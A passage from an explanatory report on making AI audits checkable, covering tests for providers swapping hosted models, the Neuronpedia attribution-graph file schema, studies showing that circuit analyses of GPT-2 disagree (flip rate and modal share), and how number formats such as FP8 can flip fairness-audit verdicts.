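A flag does not show why a provider's outputs differ. One company's version of a small Llama model differed from Meta's weights about as much as a completely different model would, but its answers also looked less varied, which a changed randomness setting could explain. Only two of the nine providers had disclosed changes that could affect outputs. One of them, Together.ai, said it rounded weights, yet it passed every test. According to the paper, Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, and the researchers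 did not share the results with any provider before publication.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) later reported weaker results for the same test. It detected rounding in smaller models less than 20% of the time and usually only about 5%, which is no better than chance for a test with a 5% false alarm rate. Different software for running the same model also produced large distances, even at a reputable provider, so the test can wrongly indicate a substitution by an honest company. The two studies do not necessarily conflict, because detection rates depend on the model, the prompts and the kind of change. A record of an equality test therefore needs to state the prompts, settings and sample size, just as a record of an explanation does.

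Partial substitution is especially hard to detect. If a provider sends a random fraction *a* of requests to another model, the average output moves only that fraction of the way towards the other model's average. The distance in this test is based on the square of the gap between averages, so it shrinks to *a*² times its value under full substitution. If a tenth of requests go elsewhere, the distance is 1% of that value. At 16%, the share of Sonnet 4 requests that the routing fault affected in its worst hour, it is about 2.6%. An auditor with a few hundred samples could easily miss substitution on that scale.

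Developers of closed models publish no reference weights, so outsiders can compare such a model only with its own earlier outputs. The bank whose hosted model labelled an applicant's income "irregular" in March and usually "stable" in September could have tested for a change this way, but only if it had saved answers to a standard set of prompts in March. It could then have compared, say, 250 March answers with 250 collected in September. A large difference between the two sets would have been good evidence that something had changed, though possibly the serving software rather than the weights. If the difference had been small, that would have been weaker evidence that nothing had changed.

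A provider could in principle prove mathematically that particular weights produced an answer. This requires the provider's cooperation, and the methods that Gao and colleagues reviewed were far too slow for large language models. One published in 2022 took 41 minutes per prediction for a small image model. The provider could instead attach a signed hash of the weights to each answer, which takes less computation. Customers could not check the hash, but a regulator or court with access to the weights could, and the provider could not later claim to have used a different model.

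### The smallest set of facts

An auditor who has the weights can identify a model almost entirely from files. For a hosted model, the record has to rely on what the provider discloses and what the customer saved at the time.

| Fact | Weights available | Weights not available |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Hash of each weight file, with the algorithm | Provider, most specific model name, and any version code or signed hash returned with the answer |
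| Text processing | Hashes of the tokenizer and chat template | Usually unknown |
| Instructions | Full system prompt | The customer's own system prompt; the provider's, if published |
| Safeguards | Name and version of each filter, and whether it intervened | Product or access level, any notice of intervention, and the model that actually answered |
| Serving | Software version and execution settings | Web address, cloud service, request number, and exact time with time zone |
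| Randomness | Temperature, other sampling settings and the seed | The same settings, where the provider lets the customer choose or see them |
| Later comparison | The files themselves, or a place that will keep them | Saved answers to a standard set of prompts from about the same date |

A hash confirms that a file is the right one, but nobody can rebuild the file from it. If a bank keeps the hash of a model and deletes the weights, a later auditor will know which model to look for but may be unable to run it. The last row therefore matters even when the weights are available today.

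Even a careful customer will be unable to fill in some cells in the right-hand column. Marking them "unknown" or "withheld", as CISA recommends for software, at least lets the auditor see how precisely the model has been identified. For most hosted models, the record will identify a particular service at a particular time, and only the provider will be able to link that to a set of weights.

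## A file format for circuit explanations and a test of their stability

Besides identifying the model, a record has to hold the explanation in a form that other people can check. Researchers already share a file format for one kind of explanation, the attribution graph. The file stores the graph in detail, but most of the information needed to rerun or test it is optional, and some has no field. Better files would not solve every problem. In an experiment on a related kind of circuit, thousands of defensible analyses of one model doing one task often led to contradictory conclusions.

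### Building an attribution graph

A language model passes text through a series of layers. Most layers have an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of artificial neurons that processes the information at each position. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe a way around this:

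1. Train a second network, called a transcoder, to imitate the MLPs. It works with features, only a few of which are active at a time, and many of them correspond to something a person can recognise.
2. Run the chosen prompt with the transcoder in place of the MLPs. Add an error term wherever the imitation is off, and fix the attention patterns at their original values, so that the output matches the original model's exactly.
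3. Calculate the strength of the link from each active feature to each later feature and to the output. This is the first feature's activity multiplied by the weight of the connection.
4. Prune the graph by removing nodes and links that have little influence on the output.
5. Label the remaining features, then change some of them and see whether the model responds as the graph predicts.

In one example, the prompt was "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and the model completed the acronym with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, which start at the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" and run through features that promote each word's first letter. Suppose the "Digital" feature has an activity of 4 and its link to a "say D" feature has a weight of 0.5. The link's strength is then 4 × 0.5 = 2. If the other links into "say D" have strengths of 1 and −0.5, its total input is 2.5,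 most of it from "Digital".

The graph describes the model with the transcoder in place, which may work differently from the original. Without error terms, an 18-layer test model with the largest transcoder predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. Adding error terms makes the outputs match on the prompt under study, but nobody can interpret those terms, and Ameisen and colleagues caution that identical outputs don't guarantee identical mechanisms. When they changed features, the effects generally matched the graphs' predictions, with some deviations.

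The method also doesn't explain why attention moved information from one word to another. "National" had little influence in the acronym graph, and the researchers suspect that it acted mainly through attention. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of attention to the graphs. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which announced free software for making the graphs, says they "(partially)" reveal the steps a model took.

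### What the file holds

Neuronpedia is a website where people can explore the internal features of language models. It can generate attribution graphs and accepts graphs from other software if they follow its schema. Lin (2025) explains in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* that the site needs a compatible format to save and display graphs properly, and that Anthropic's data formats were the starting point. Neuronpedia's *Upload Graph & Feature Details Instructions and Validators* describes the schema's fields.

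| Part of the file | Required | Optional |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | A short label, the model's name, the prompt and its tokens | Creator, date, free-text description |
| Transcoder | Nothing | Its name on Neuronpedia, or web addresses |
| Nodes | Identifier, feature number, layer, position in the text, type, label | Activity, influence on the output |
| Links | Start, end, strength | Nothing |
| Method | Nothing | Name and version of the software, generation settings, pruning thresholds |
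| Display | A section for the saved view, which may be empty | Nodes that the user pinned or grouped |

Another institution could read such a file easily. The nodes and links have fixed names and types, so a program could compare two graphs link by link, which it could not do with two pictures. But the schema would accept a file with a blank model name and an empty list of nodes.

The schema identifies the model only loosely, since it accepts a name such as "gemma-2-2b" and has no field for a hash of the weights. Omitting the transcoder is an even bigger problem. Feature 253 in one transcoder is unrelated to feature 253 in another, so nobody can look up a file's features without knowing which transcoder they came from.

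The optional pruning thresholds determine which features a reader sees. The software keeps the smallest set of nodes whose combined influence reaches the threshold. Suppose five nodes account for 45%, 25%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the influence. A threshold of 0.8 keeps the first three, and a threshold of 0.9 keeps the first four. If the file doesn't state the threshold, a reader who can't find the fourth feature won't know whether it was inactive or pruned. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) presents the free software, which lets users choose the thresholds. Its sample code keeps links that account for 95% of the influence, whereas the example value in Neuronpedia's schema is 98%.

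Each node must have a label, but the schema has no field for who or what wrote it. Lin gives an example of why this matters. One automatic method labelled a feature "citation numbers". A newer method also used the token that came after the text that activated the feature most, and labelled the feature "say 8" because that token was always the number 8. The two labels would give an auditor quite different ideas of what the model was doing.

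The schema also lacks fields for the random seed, the number format and any faithfulness score. The seed matters least, because calculating the links for a given prompt and transcoder involves no random sampling. A different number format could shift the link strengths slightly and push a link across the pruning threshold. The lack of faithfulness results is more serious. Hanna and colleagues mention a replacement score, which measures how much of the graph's influence runs through features rather than error terms. A reader could calculate something similar, but only from the links that survived pruning. The schema also has no field for the experiments in step 5, which are the best evidence that the graph describes the real model.

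A careful analyst could add some of this, because Neuronpedia lets users put their own entries in the settings. But one analyst might write "seed" and another "random_state", and a program comparing their files would treat these as different settings even though they mean the same thing.

Neuronpedia designed its schema for sharing research, so it understandably lacks some fields that an audit standard needs. Those fields would be easy to add. A harder problem is that each file holds a single graph, so a reader cannot tell whether another competent analyst would have drawn a similar one.

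### One task, 15,840 analyses

Users of feature attribution ran into this problem first. Jang and Jo's methods gave conflicting explanations of one heart trace, and the tools that Blattner and colleagues tested explained the same credit refusals differently. Circuit analysis gives the analyst even more choices.

*Explanation Multiplicity*, by Ajay Mahale, tests how much those choices would matter if a company used a circuit in its Annex IV file under the EU's AI Act. Unlike Neuronpedia's graphs, the paper's circuits are made of the model's own components (144 attention heads and 12 MLPs, with 32,491 possible connections) and describe how the model does a task over many prompts rather than how it produced one output. The results therefore don't measure how stable attribution graphs are.

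The model was GPT-2 small, an early and very small language model. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". To find a circuit, the analyst estimates how much the output would change if each connection were disabled, ranks the connections and keeps the top ones. Mahale varied seven choices in this process and took every option from published software.

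| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| What the search measures when ranking connections | 7 |
| How to disable a connection | 7 |
| How to alter the prompt, for the five ways of disabling that use an altered prompt | 4 |
| How to score the finished circuit | 4 |
| Threshold that decides the circuit's size | 3 |
| Wording of the prompts | 2 |
| Random seed, which selects the prompts | 5 |

Five ways of disabling a connection need an altered prompt, which can be made in four ways, and two need none, so there are 5 × 4 + 2 = 22 combinations. Multiplying by the other choices gives 22 × 7 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 18,480 analyses. Every analysis using one of the seven search measures crashed because of a software fault, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of those, no circuit met the threshold, so 7,561 produced a result.

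A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short claim about where in the model the behaviour arises and how widely it is spread. The most common claim (41.1% of results) was that the behaviour is spread widely and mainly in the early layers. The next most common (28.5%) was that it depends on a few components, mainly in the late layers. An authority that received both claims about the same model would have good reason to doubt both.

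### The flip rate and the modal share

Mahale summarises the disagreement with two numbers. The modal share is the fraction of analyses that reached the most common claim. The flip rate, F, is the probability that two different analyses, picked at random, reached different claims:

F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / (N(N − 1)).

Here N is the number of analyses, n is the number that reached a particular claim, and the sum runs over all the claims.

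Suppose ten analyses split 6, 3 and 1 among three claims. The sum is 6 × 5 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 36, and N(N − 1) is 10 × 9 = 90, so F = 1 − 36/90 = 0.6. The modal share is 6/10, also 0.6. If a regulator required a modal share of at least 0.8, the company could not file the claim. With a split of 9 and 1, F would be 0.2 and the modal share 0.9, so the company could file it.

F can change while the modal share stays the same. If the four dissenting analyses had each reached a different claim, the modal share would still be 0.6, but F would rise to 0.67. F also depends on how many claims are possible. With two equally common claims it is about 0.5, and with nine it is about 0.89.

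In the experiment, F was 73.2% and the modal share was 41.1%. Before the main run, Mahale had registered a plan with three possible requirements for the modal share, 80%, 90% and 95%. The result was far below all three. Even the simplest claim in the study, which had only two versions and was meant for people affected by a decision, differed in 39.5% of pairs and had a modal share of 72.9%.

Two real auditors might disagree less than 73% of the time, because the experiment gives every combination of settings equal weight, whereas auditors might mostly use the same popular software with its default settings. Any extra agreement would then come from this shared habit, so it would not show that the conclusion holds under other defensible choices.

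### Can a regulator fix the settings?

One remedy is to standardise the choice that causes the most disagreement. The next table shows how much disagreement would remain if everyone made just one of the choices the same way.

| Choice that everyone makes the same way | Remaining flip rate |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Score for the finished circuit | 59.4% |
| Way of disabling connections | 70.1% |
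| What the search measures | 70.2% |
| Size threshold | 70.7% |
| Way of altering the prompt | 70.9% |
| Wording of the prompts | 72.3% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |

Fixing the score reduces disagreement between claims more than fixing any other setting, but by less than a fifth. A regulator could also easily fix the wrong setting. The methods of disabling connections and altering the prompt together account for 78.8% of the variation in circuit size, and the score for only 0.7%. A regulator who looked only at the circuits would therefore standardise those two methods, which barely affect the claims companies file.

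If a regulator fixed every setting, any two analysts would get the same circuit. That would make the claim reproducible but not stable, because other equally defensible settings might have produced the opposite claim.

Vaguer claims agree more often, as Blattner and colleagues found when they grouped credit factors into broad categories. When the claim named only the main layers and left out the circuit's size, the flip rate fell to 57.3%. Part of the remaining disagreement came from comparing circuits of very different sizes, from 10 connections to 10,000. Among circuits of equal size, the claim about layers still differed in 27.1% of pairs.

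This last figure is the fairest summary of the experiment, because a circuit's size depends heavily on the analyst's threshold and is weak evidence about the model. But the figure averages over very different cases. Circuits with 5,000 or more connections involve so much of the model that they all led to the same claim. When claims included size, circuits with 2,000 connections or fewer led to different claims in 34% to 58% of same-size pairs.

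### How far to trust the result

The circuits do carry some information. Mahale generated random circuits of the same sizes and put them through the same program. Among circuits of equal size, the claims differed in 42.3% of pairs of random circuits and 27.5% of pairs of real ones. Pooling circuits of all sizes makes the random ones look more stable, with claims differing in 67.7% of pairs against 73.2% for the real ones, but only because large random circuits always produce the same claim.

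The discarded analyses are a bigger concern. Only 13 of 3,960 analyses failed to produce a circuit when comprehensiveness was the score, but 3,083 failed when it was sufficiency, so comprehensiveness accounts for 52% of the surviving results instead of the planned 25%. Since the score is the most influential choice, a more even mix could have produced a noticeably different flip rate. The plan fixed the discard rule in advance, so Mahale could not have adjusted it to suit the result.

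It is also debatable whether all the analyses were defensible. About a third of the surviving circuits had only ten connections, and circuits that small got the right answer only about half the time. They met the threshold on their own score, but many analysts would have seen their accuracy and tried again. On the other hand, the study covers only the options in one software library, and other defensible methods might have added to the disagreement.

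The study covers one small model and one task, and results may differ for larger models. Mahale registered a plan to repeat it on Pythia-160m, which has a different architecture, and promised to publish the result whatever the outcome. The replication had not begun when the paper came out in August 2026, and there seems to be no published result yet.

### Different circuits, one mechanism

Two circuits may look different and still carry out the same computation. If so, differences between circuits would overstate the disagreement about how the model works. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for this objection.

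The researchers studied five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. The models had to copy from a repeated pattern, such as producing "D" after "A B C D … A B C". The researchers sorted words into four bands by how often they occurred in the training data and added a mixed fifth set. They searched for a circuit three times for each set in each model, with fresh prompts each time, which gave 75 circuits.

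The test compared circuits by Jaccard overlap, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits with 100 connections each, 50 of them shared, have an overlap of 50/150, or 0.33. In the largest model, circuits from the same band had an average overlap of only 0.39, close to the 0.37 average for circuits from different bands. An analyst who compared only circuits from different bands might well have concluded that the model handles rare and common words differently.

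Several tests suggested that the circuits did the same job:

- A circuit from one search kept between 99% and 102% of its accuracy, on average, on the prompts from another search in the same band.
- Some connections appeared in circuits for only one band. Adding them to the connections that all the circuits shared helped the other bands 81% to 97% as much as their own.
- In the four larger models, the researchers took the internal activity for a prompt from one band and inserted it into a run on a prompt from another. The output followed the inserted activity at least 94% of the time.

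Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small models that used two different rules, and the same tests detected the difference. This makes it less likely that the tests were too weak to detect one. But the circuits were not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits from the rarer bands scored 92.1% on common words, while circuits from the common bands scored 71.7% on rarer words. The researchers attribute this gap to the rare-word circuits being larger.

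Mahale replies that the circuits in *Explanation Multiplicity* did not behave alike. Pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 60.3% of prompts, which is hardly more than chance. For example, two unrelated circuits that are each right on 70% of prompts will both be right on 49% and both be wrong on 9%, so they will agree on 58%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.015 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

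A kappa that low is good evidence that the circuits were not interchangeable, but weaker evidence that they represent different mechanisms, since two imperfect copies of one mechanism could fail on different prompts. The two studies could both be right, because Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the words and kept the method fixed, while Mahale changed the method.

Even if every circuit reflected the same mechanism, one file would still list early layers and another late layers, and an auditor could not tell from the files that they were compatible. It is better to repeat the search and report the connections that recur. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend keeping only those that appear in most of the searches. In the four larger Pythia models, the connections found with at least three of the five sets of words performed almost as well as the full circuits.

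Their work also shows that a circuit's accuracy means little without a description of the test. The strict test keeps only the connections in the circuit. A looser test, which most researchers use, keeps every outgoing connection from every component in the circuit, including connections the search rejected. In the largest model, switching to the looser test raised the accuracy of the connections common to all five sets by 85 percentage points.

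### Noise and ties

Some of the disagreement between circuits comes from using too few prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard measured this with the bootstrap in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025). They drew 100 new sets of prompts at random from the original set, with some prompts repeated and others left out, and searched for a circuit with each set. Across three small language models and three tasks, the circuits had an average overlap of 0.56. With reworded prompts, the average was 0.80.

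The effect of disabling a connection varies a lot from prompt to prompt. When the researchers disabled connections one at a time in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's effect was often about half its average. With the fast approximations that most analysts use, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

Changing the method had even larger effects. For one task, the researchers used seven variants of the method to find circuits in a Llama model. One circuit had an overlap of 0.09 with the most typical of the seven. Yet six of the seven were about equally faithful, giving a different answer from the full model on 19% or 20% of prompts, so an analyst would have had no obvious reason to prefer one of the six. These circuits had only 10 to 33 connections, so a few changes could reduce the overlap considerably.

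Méloux and colleagues suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resampled sets of prompts. They stress that the figure is tentative. The threshold may also be too strict, since the circuits in the copying task performed equally well with much less overlap. A record would be more informative if it gave both the overlap and the results of testing each circuit on the others' prompts.

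More prompts would reduce the noise, but they can't help us choose between explanations that fit equally well, a problem statisticians call non-identifiability. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with a network small enough to check exhaustively. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It contained 85 circuits that each computed this function perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit could be read as 535.8 different arrangements of logic gates, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations.

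The number of explanations grew with the size of the network but fell as the researchers trained a network on more tasks at once, up to four. These figures may therefore not carry over to language models, which perform many tasks. Still, none of the networks had exactly one interpretation of this kind.

Whether ties matter depends on what the auditor wants to know. Méloux and colleagues note that an explanation can be useful without being unique, provided it predicts what the model will do or shows how to change it. If a company wants to show that disabling a component stops a harmful behaviour, it can demonstrate the effect, even if disabling another component would also have worked. But if the company claims that the model made a decision in one particular way, a rival explanation that fits just as well undermines the claim.

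### A test to pass before filing

Mahale proposes that anyone who files a claim based on a circuit should follow five steps:

1. List the choices in the analysis and every option that a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each.
2. Publish the fixed program that turns a circuit into a claim. It may not be a language model, whose own variability would add to the disagreement.
3. Run all the combinations and calculate the modal share and the flip rate.
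4. File the claim only if the modal share reaches the required level, such as 80%.
5. Report both numbers, how many analyses each option led the analyst to discard, and separate results for groups such as circuits of equal size.

This approach is attractive because a regulator would only have to set the required level and check the working, without deciding which method is correct. A company could run the whole procedure on a small model, but the computing time would rise steeply with model size. Bayat Makou and colleagues needed about 736 hours of GPU time for their work on models with at most 1.4 billion weights.

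The test has loopholes. The company chooses the list of options, so it could leave out the ones that cause disagreement, and a regulator would need its own experts to notice. A vague enough claim will always pass. If the program turned every circuit into "the model uses several of its layers", the modal share would be 100% and the claim would be worthless. The fourth step checks only how common the most common claim is, so the rules should require the company to file that claim. Unanimous analyses can still be wrong if they share a flaw, so the file would also need evidence of faithfulness.

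### When two papers disagree

Peer review doesn't reliably catch these problems. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers, from 2023 and 2024, that gave conflicting explanations of how small neural networks learn a kind of abstract arithmetic. Each explanation seemed credible on its own. In 2025, a third paper concluded that both were partly right but couldn't be compared directly because their methods differed. Anyone who had relied on the first paper in the meantime would have had no warning of this.

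Lan and colleagues propose continuous review as a supplement to peer review. Researchers would post replications, failed attempts and criticisms on a shared platform at any time, and the advice that held up would become guidelines for auditors. Software would track the assumptions each claim depends on. If someone refuted an assumption, everyone following a claim that relied on it would get an alert.

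Some researchers worry that standards would come too early or discourage new methods. Lan and colleagues answer that the guidelines should cover only the minimum and remain open to revision. They also warn against treating a completed checklist as proof of quality. One of their precedents is MIAME, a 2001 standard that lists what biologists must report about gene-activity experiments so that others can interpret and repeat them. It does not prescribe which methods to use.

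The platform does not exist yet, and it would depend on researchers doing checks that bring them little credit. Even a simpler version would help auditors. If each explanation record named the method and version that produced it, an institution that learned of a flaw in the method could search its files for every decision that relied on that method. With Neuronpedia's current format, it could do this only for graphs whose creators had chosen to fill in the software version.

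## A fairness audit repeated on different hardware

Two analysts who use the same methods can still get different results because their computers may do the arithmetic differently. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) measured how much this matters for fairness audits, which check whether a model treats groups such as men and women similarly. They kept each model's weights fixed and changed how the computer ran it. Changes in arithmetic alone reversed the model's decisions about a few people but didn't reverse any audit verdicts in the tests they had planned. Lower-precision number formats, which companies often use, reversed far more decisions and some verdicts.

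### Why identical weights give different scores

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of binary digits, so they round. The FP32 format keeps 23 digits after the leading digit, FP16 keeps 10 and BF16 keeps 7. Each lost digit doubles the gap between neighbouring numbers that the format can represent. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) measured the smallest differences in one language model's output scores. They were 8 times larger in BF16 than in FP16, and 8,192 times larger in FP16 than in FP32. These ratios are 2³ and 2¹³, as expected from losing 3 and 13 digits.

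Because of rounding, the order in which a computer adds numbers can change the sum. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts with 1.00 and adds 0.004, it gets 1.004, which it rounds to 1.00, and the second 0.004 is rounded away too. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.008, then 1.008, which it rounds to 1.01. A large language model does billions of additions for every word, and the graphics chips (GPUs) that run it split them among many small processors.

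The order can also depend on other users' requests. A server handles several requests together in a batch, and its software may split up the sums differently for different batch sizes, as *LLM-42* (2026) explains. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, as quoted by Willison, calls changes in server load the main reason hosted models give inconsistent answers even when they always pick the most likely word.

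Software defaults are another cause. On recent NVIDIA chips, the machine-learning library TensorFlow uses TF32 by default, a setting that rounds FP32 numbers to 10 binary digits before multiplying them. Zhang and Chu warn that a label such as "float32" therefore describes how a computer stores numbers, but not how it multiplies them.

A tiny difference can grow in generated text because each word depends on the words before it. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared BF16 with FP16 on the same prompts, with no random word choice. The outputs differed on 59% of mathematics problems and on 64% to 70% of coding problems. When both runs used FP32, every output matched. A decision based on a single score is simpler because there are no later words in which the difference can grow.

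### When a decision flips

Let *s* be the exact score, *t* the threshold and δ the numerical error. The model accepts anyone whose computed score, *s* + δ, is at least *t*. The error turns an acceptance into a refusal if s ≥ t > s + δ, and a refusal into an acceptance if s < t ≤ s + δ. In both cases the threshold lies between the exact score and the computed one, so a flip requires

|s − t| ≤ |δ|.

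For example, suppose the threshold is 0.5, an applicant's exact score is 0.50003 and the error is −0.00005. The computed score is 0.49998, so the model refuses the applicant, because the error is larger than the 0.00003 between the exact score and the threshold. The direction of the error matters too. With an error of +0.00005, the computed score would have been 0.50008 and the model would have accepted the applicant. An applicant with an exact score of 0.501 would be accepted with either error.

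The number of flips also depends on how many people are close to the threshold. If 100,000 applicants had scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, about five would be between 0.5 and 0.50005. An error of −0.00005 on every score would change those five approvals to refusals.

Errors shift a group's acceptance rate more when they all go in one direction, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Zhang and Chu found one-way errors on an Apple chip, where all 31 decisions that changed in one employment model went from rejection to selection. Among the 71 people just below the threshold, the decision changed for 27 of the 38 men but only 4 of the 33 women. The researchers treat this as an illustration of the mechanism and do not claim that the chip disadvantages women.

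### Four tasks and five models

Zhang and Chu used four public datasets to predict income and employment for people in California's census survey, approval of Californian home loans, and 30-day readmission of US hospital patients with diabetes. For each task, they trained a logistic regression, a small neural network and a set of decision trees. They also used two published language models, with 4 billion and 24 billion weights. They gave each language model a person's record as text and a question to answer with one of two words. The score was the difference in the model's support for the two words.

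The records, thresholds and audit code stayed the same throughout. The researchers set the thresholds before scoring any test records and ran nearly every combination of model and settings twice.

The audits used several tests. The demographic parity gap is the highest selection rate of any group minus the lowest. The equalized odds gap compares error rates. It is the larger of two spreads between groups, one in the share of true cases selected and the other in the share of false cases selected. Zhang and Chu counted a gap of up to 0.05 as a pass, but this is their own diagnostic tolerance and has no legal force. They also applied the four-fifths rule from US employment guidelines, which treats a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is below 80% of the highest group's.

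The table shows how many decisions changed on an NVIDIA H100, a common chip for running AI models. The reference was FP64, a very precise number format, for the smaller language model and strict FP32 for the larger one.

| Language model | Decisions | Strict FP32 | TF32 | BF16 | FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights | 204,204 | 0 | 41 | 586 | 3,654 |
| 24 billion weights | 89,133 | Reference | 23 | 580 | 3,059 |

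Only the change to TF32 isolates arithmetic. The BF16 and FP8 runs also changed other software, and FP8 rounds the weights themselves.

TF32 flipped about 0.02% of the smaller model's decisions, but which decisions flipped varied by chip. The H100 flipped 41 and the RTX 4090, another NVIDIA chip, flipped 39. Both chips flipped 22 of the 58 decisions that flipped on at least one of them, an overlap of 0.38. Changes in arithmetic alone never flipped a decision by the logistic regressions or decision trees. TF32 flipped five of the small neural networks' decisions, and the Apple chip's default settings flipped 44.

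None of the 312 verdicts in the planned tests changed when only the arithmetic differed, although for 11 of them at least one setting flipped enough decisions to make a change possible. In later checks, some alternative statistical tests changed one verdict each, in groups with very few selected people. With the census records weighted to represent California's population, the smaller model's income gap between men and women moved from 0.04999 to 0.0501 on one chip and 0.0503 on another. This turned a pass into a fail only because the gap was already almost exactly at the limit.

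### The audit that passed in FP8

FP8 changed 1.8% of the smaller language model's decisions and 3.4% of the larger one's. The clearest changes in verdict came from the larger model's employment audit, which compared men and women in 20,000 records. The model predicted whether each person had a job, so "selected" means it predicted yes.

| How the model ran | Selected | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
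|---|---|---|---|
| Strict FP32 | 44.7% | 0.0567 (fail) | 0.0515 (fail) |
| BF16, same software | 46.3% | 0.0554 (fail) | 0.0520 (fail) |
| BF16, served with vLLM | 46.1% | 0.0516 (fail) | 0.0464 (pass) |
| FP8, served with vLLM | 54.4% | 0.0417 (pass) | 0.0394 (pass) |

The result varied with the software as well as the number format. Switching to vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, was enough for the model to pass the equalized odds test, although that change could easily be due to chance in the sample.

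The FP8 model passed largely because it selected more people. It raised most scores, and 2,044 of the 2,156 decisions that changed were new selections. The selection rate rose from 41.9% to 52.3% for women and from 47.6% to 56.5% for men, so the gap shrank from 5.7 to 4.2 percentage points. Lowering the threshold could have had a similar effect.

Zhang and Chu checked this by selecting only the 8,948 people with the highest FP8 scores, the same number the reference had selected. The demographic parity gap was then 0.0541, which fails. The equalized odds gap still passed at 0.0481, but its difference from the reference was small enough to be due to chance. The researchers conclude that the results do not show FP8 to be fairer. The same trained model could still pass or fail depending on how a company ran it.

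The verdict is also uncertain because the audit used a sample of people. Resampling the 20,000 records gave a 95% interval of 0.043 to 0.070 for the reference's demographic parity gap, which includes the tolerance of 0.05. At the planned thresholds, pass-fail verdicts changed only when their interval included 0.05. For the smaller language model, the logistic regressions and the neural networks combined, 6 of the 17 verdicts with 0.05 inside their interval changed, and none of the other 43 did. For the larger language model, 2 of the 5 verdicts with 0.05 inside their interval changed, and none of the other 15 did.

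This pattern may not hold generally. The planned employment threshold was a poor one for the smaller model, which selected fewer than 0.1% of people. The researchers later tried a more realistic threshold, and FP8 cut the equalized odds gap there from 0.0736 to 0.0458. The reference's interval was 0.065 to 0.081, so the result changed from a clear fail to a pass.

No four-fifths verdict changed under any settings. Retraining the small neural networks with a new random seed had a much larger effect than changing the arithmetic alone, altering 3.4% to 8.0% of decisions on each task and 6 of 60 verdicts. But an auditor would normally treat a retrained model as a new one, while a company could switch to FP8 after the audit without changing the model's name or version.

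### The audit stability protocol

Zhang and Chu call a full set of execution settings an "execution contract", and propose that auditors follow six steps:

1. **Declare** the settings to test before scoring anyone. They should include those the company uses, strict FP32 and a precise reference. The auditor also declares the groups, tests and any weighting.
2. **Check** the settings by having the software report them and by running a test multiplication with a known answer. In the employment audit, the error was 0.00000042 in strict FP32 and 0.0003 in TF32, so a wrong setting would be obvious.
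3. **Score** every record at least twice under each setting.
4. **Measure** how many decisions flip, and find each statistic's "stability interval", which runs from its lowest value in any run to its highest.
5. **Classify** each verdict as robust if every run agrees, and otherwise as dependent on the settings. Report separately whether sampling leaves it uncertain.
6. **Resolve** any dependence by auditing the settings the company actually uses or by allowing fewer settings.

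The auditor chooses the settings because a company could otherwise list only those under which it passes. Mahale's test for circuits has this loophole. Even a robust verdict covers only the listed settings.

Zhang and Chu also provide a sample record for the employment audit.

| Field | What the sample record contains |
|---|---|
| Model | Name, revision, exact number of weights (24,011,361,280) and a fingerprint of the weights |
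| Records | The dataset, its 20,000 records, the groups and their minimum sizes |
| Decision | The rule for selecting someone, the threshold and how the researchers set it |
| Tests | The two gaps, the tolerance and the method of resampling |
| Software and hardware | For each setting, software versions, number and type of chips, and number formats |
| Settings and checks | Whether TF32 was on, and the error in the test multiplication; for vLLM, "none reported by the engine" |
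| Runs | For each run, a hash of all the scores |
| Results | Both gaps under each setting, with pass or fail |
| Stability interval | Demographic parity: 0.0567 to 0.0568 for arithmetic alone (robust), 0.0417 to 0.0568 for all five settings (dependent) |
| Sampling interval | Demographic parity: 0.043 to 0.070 |

Another institution that reruns the audit can compare hashes of the scores to check whether all 20,000 match. The two strict FP32 runs gave the same hash. With BF16 in vLLM, the first two runs matched, but a third gave a different hash and changed four decisions. The FP8 result was reproducible, with the same hash in all three runs, but it was not stable, because FP8 passed tests that the reference failed.

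Zhang and Chu acknowledge that the sample record does not meet the protocol's standard. They did not record the versions of the low-level mathematics libraries or how vLLM grouped records into batches. The record also prints only the first eight characters of each hash, which is enough to catch an accidental difference, but a record meant to expose deliberate changes should keep all 64.

Strict FP32 costs much more than ordinary use. On a rented H100 at $3.49 an hour, a million decisions by the smaller language model cost $42.49 in strict FP32, $9.81 in TF32 and $5.63 in BF16. The larger model needed 115.68 chip-hours per million decisions in strict FP32, 22.5 times as many as in BF16. Scoring the 20,000 employment records once with the larger model in strict FP32 would take about 2.3 chip-hours and cost about $8. An auditor could easily afford this for one audit, though the cost rises with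 the size of the model.

An auditor of a hosted model cannot choose or check its settings. Zhang and Chu propose marking these settings as unverified in the record.

### What a run manifest makes checkable

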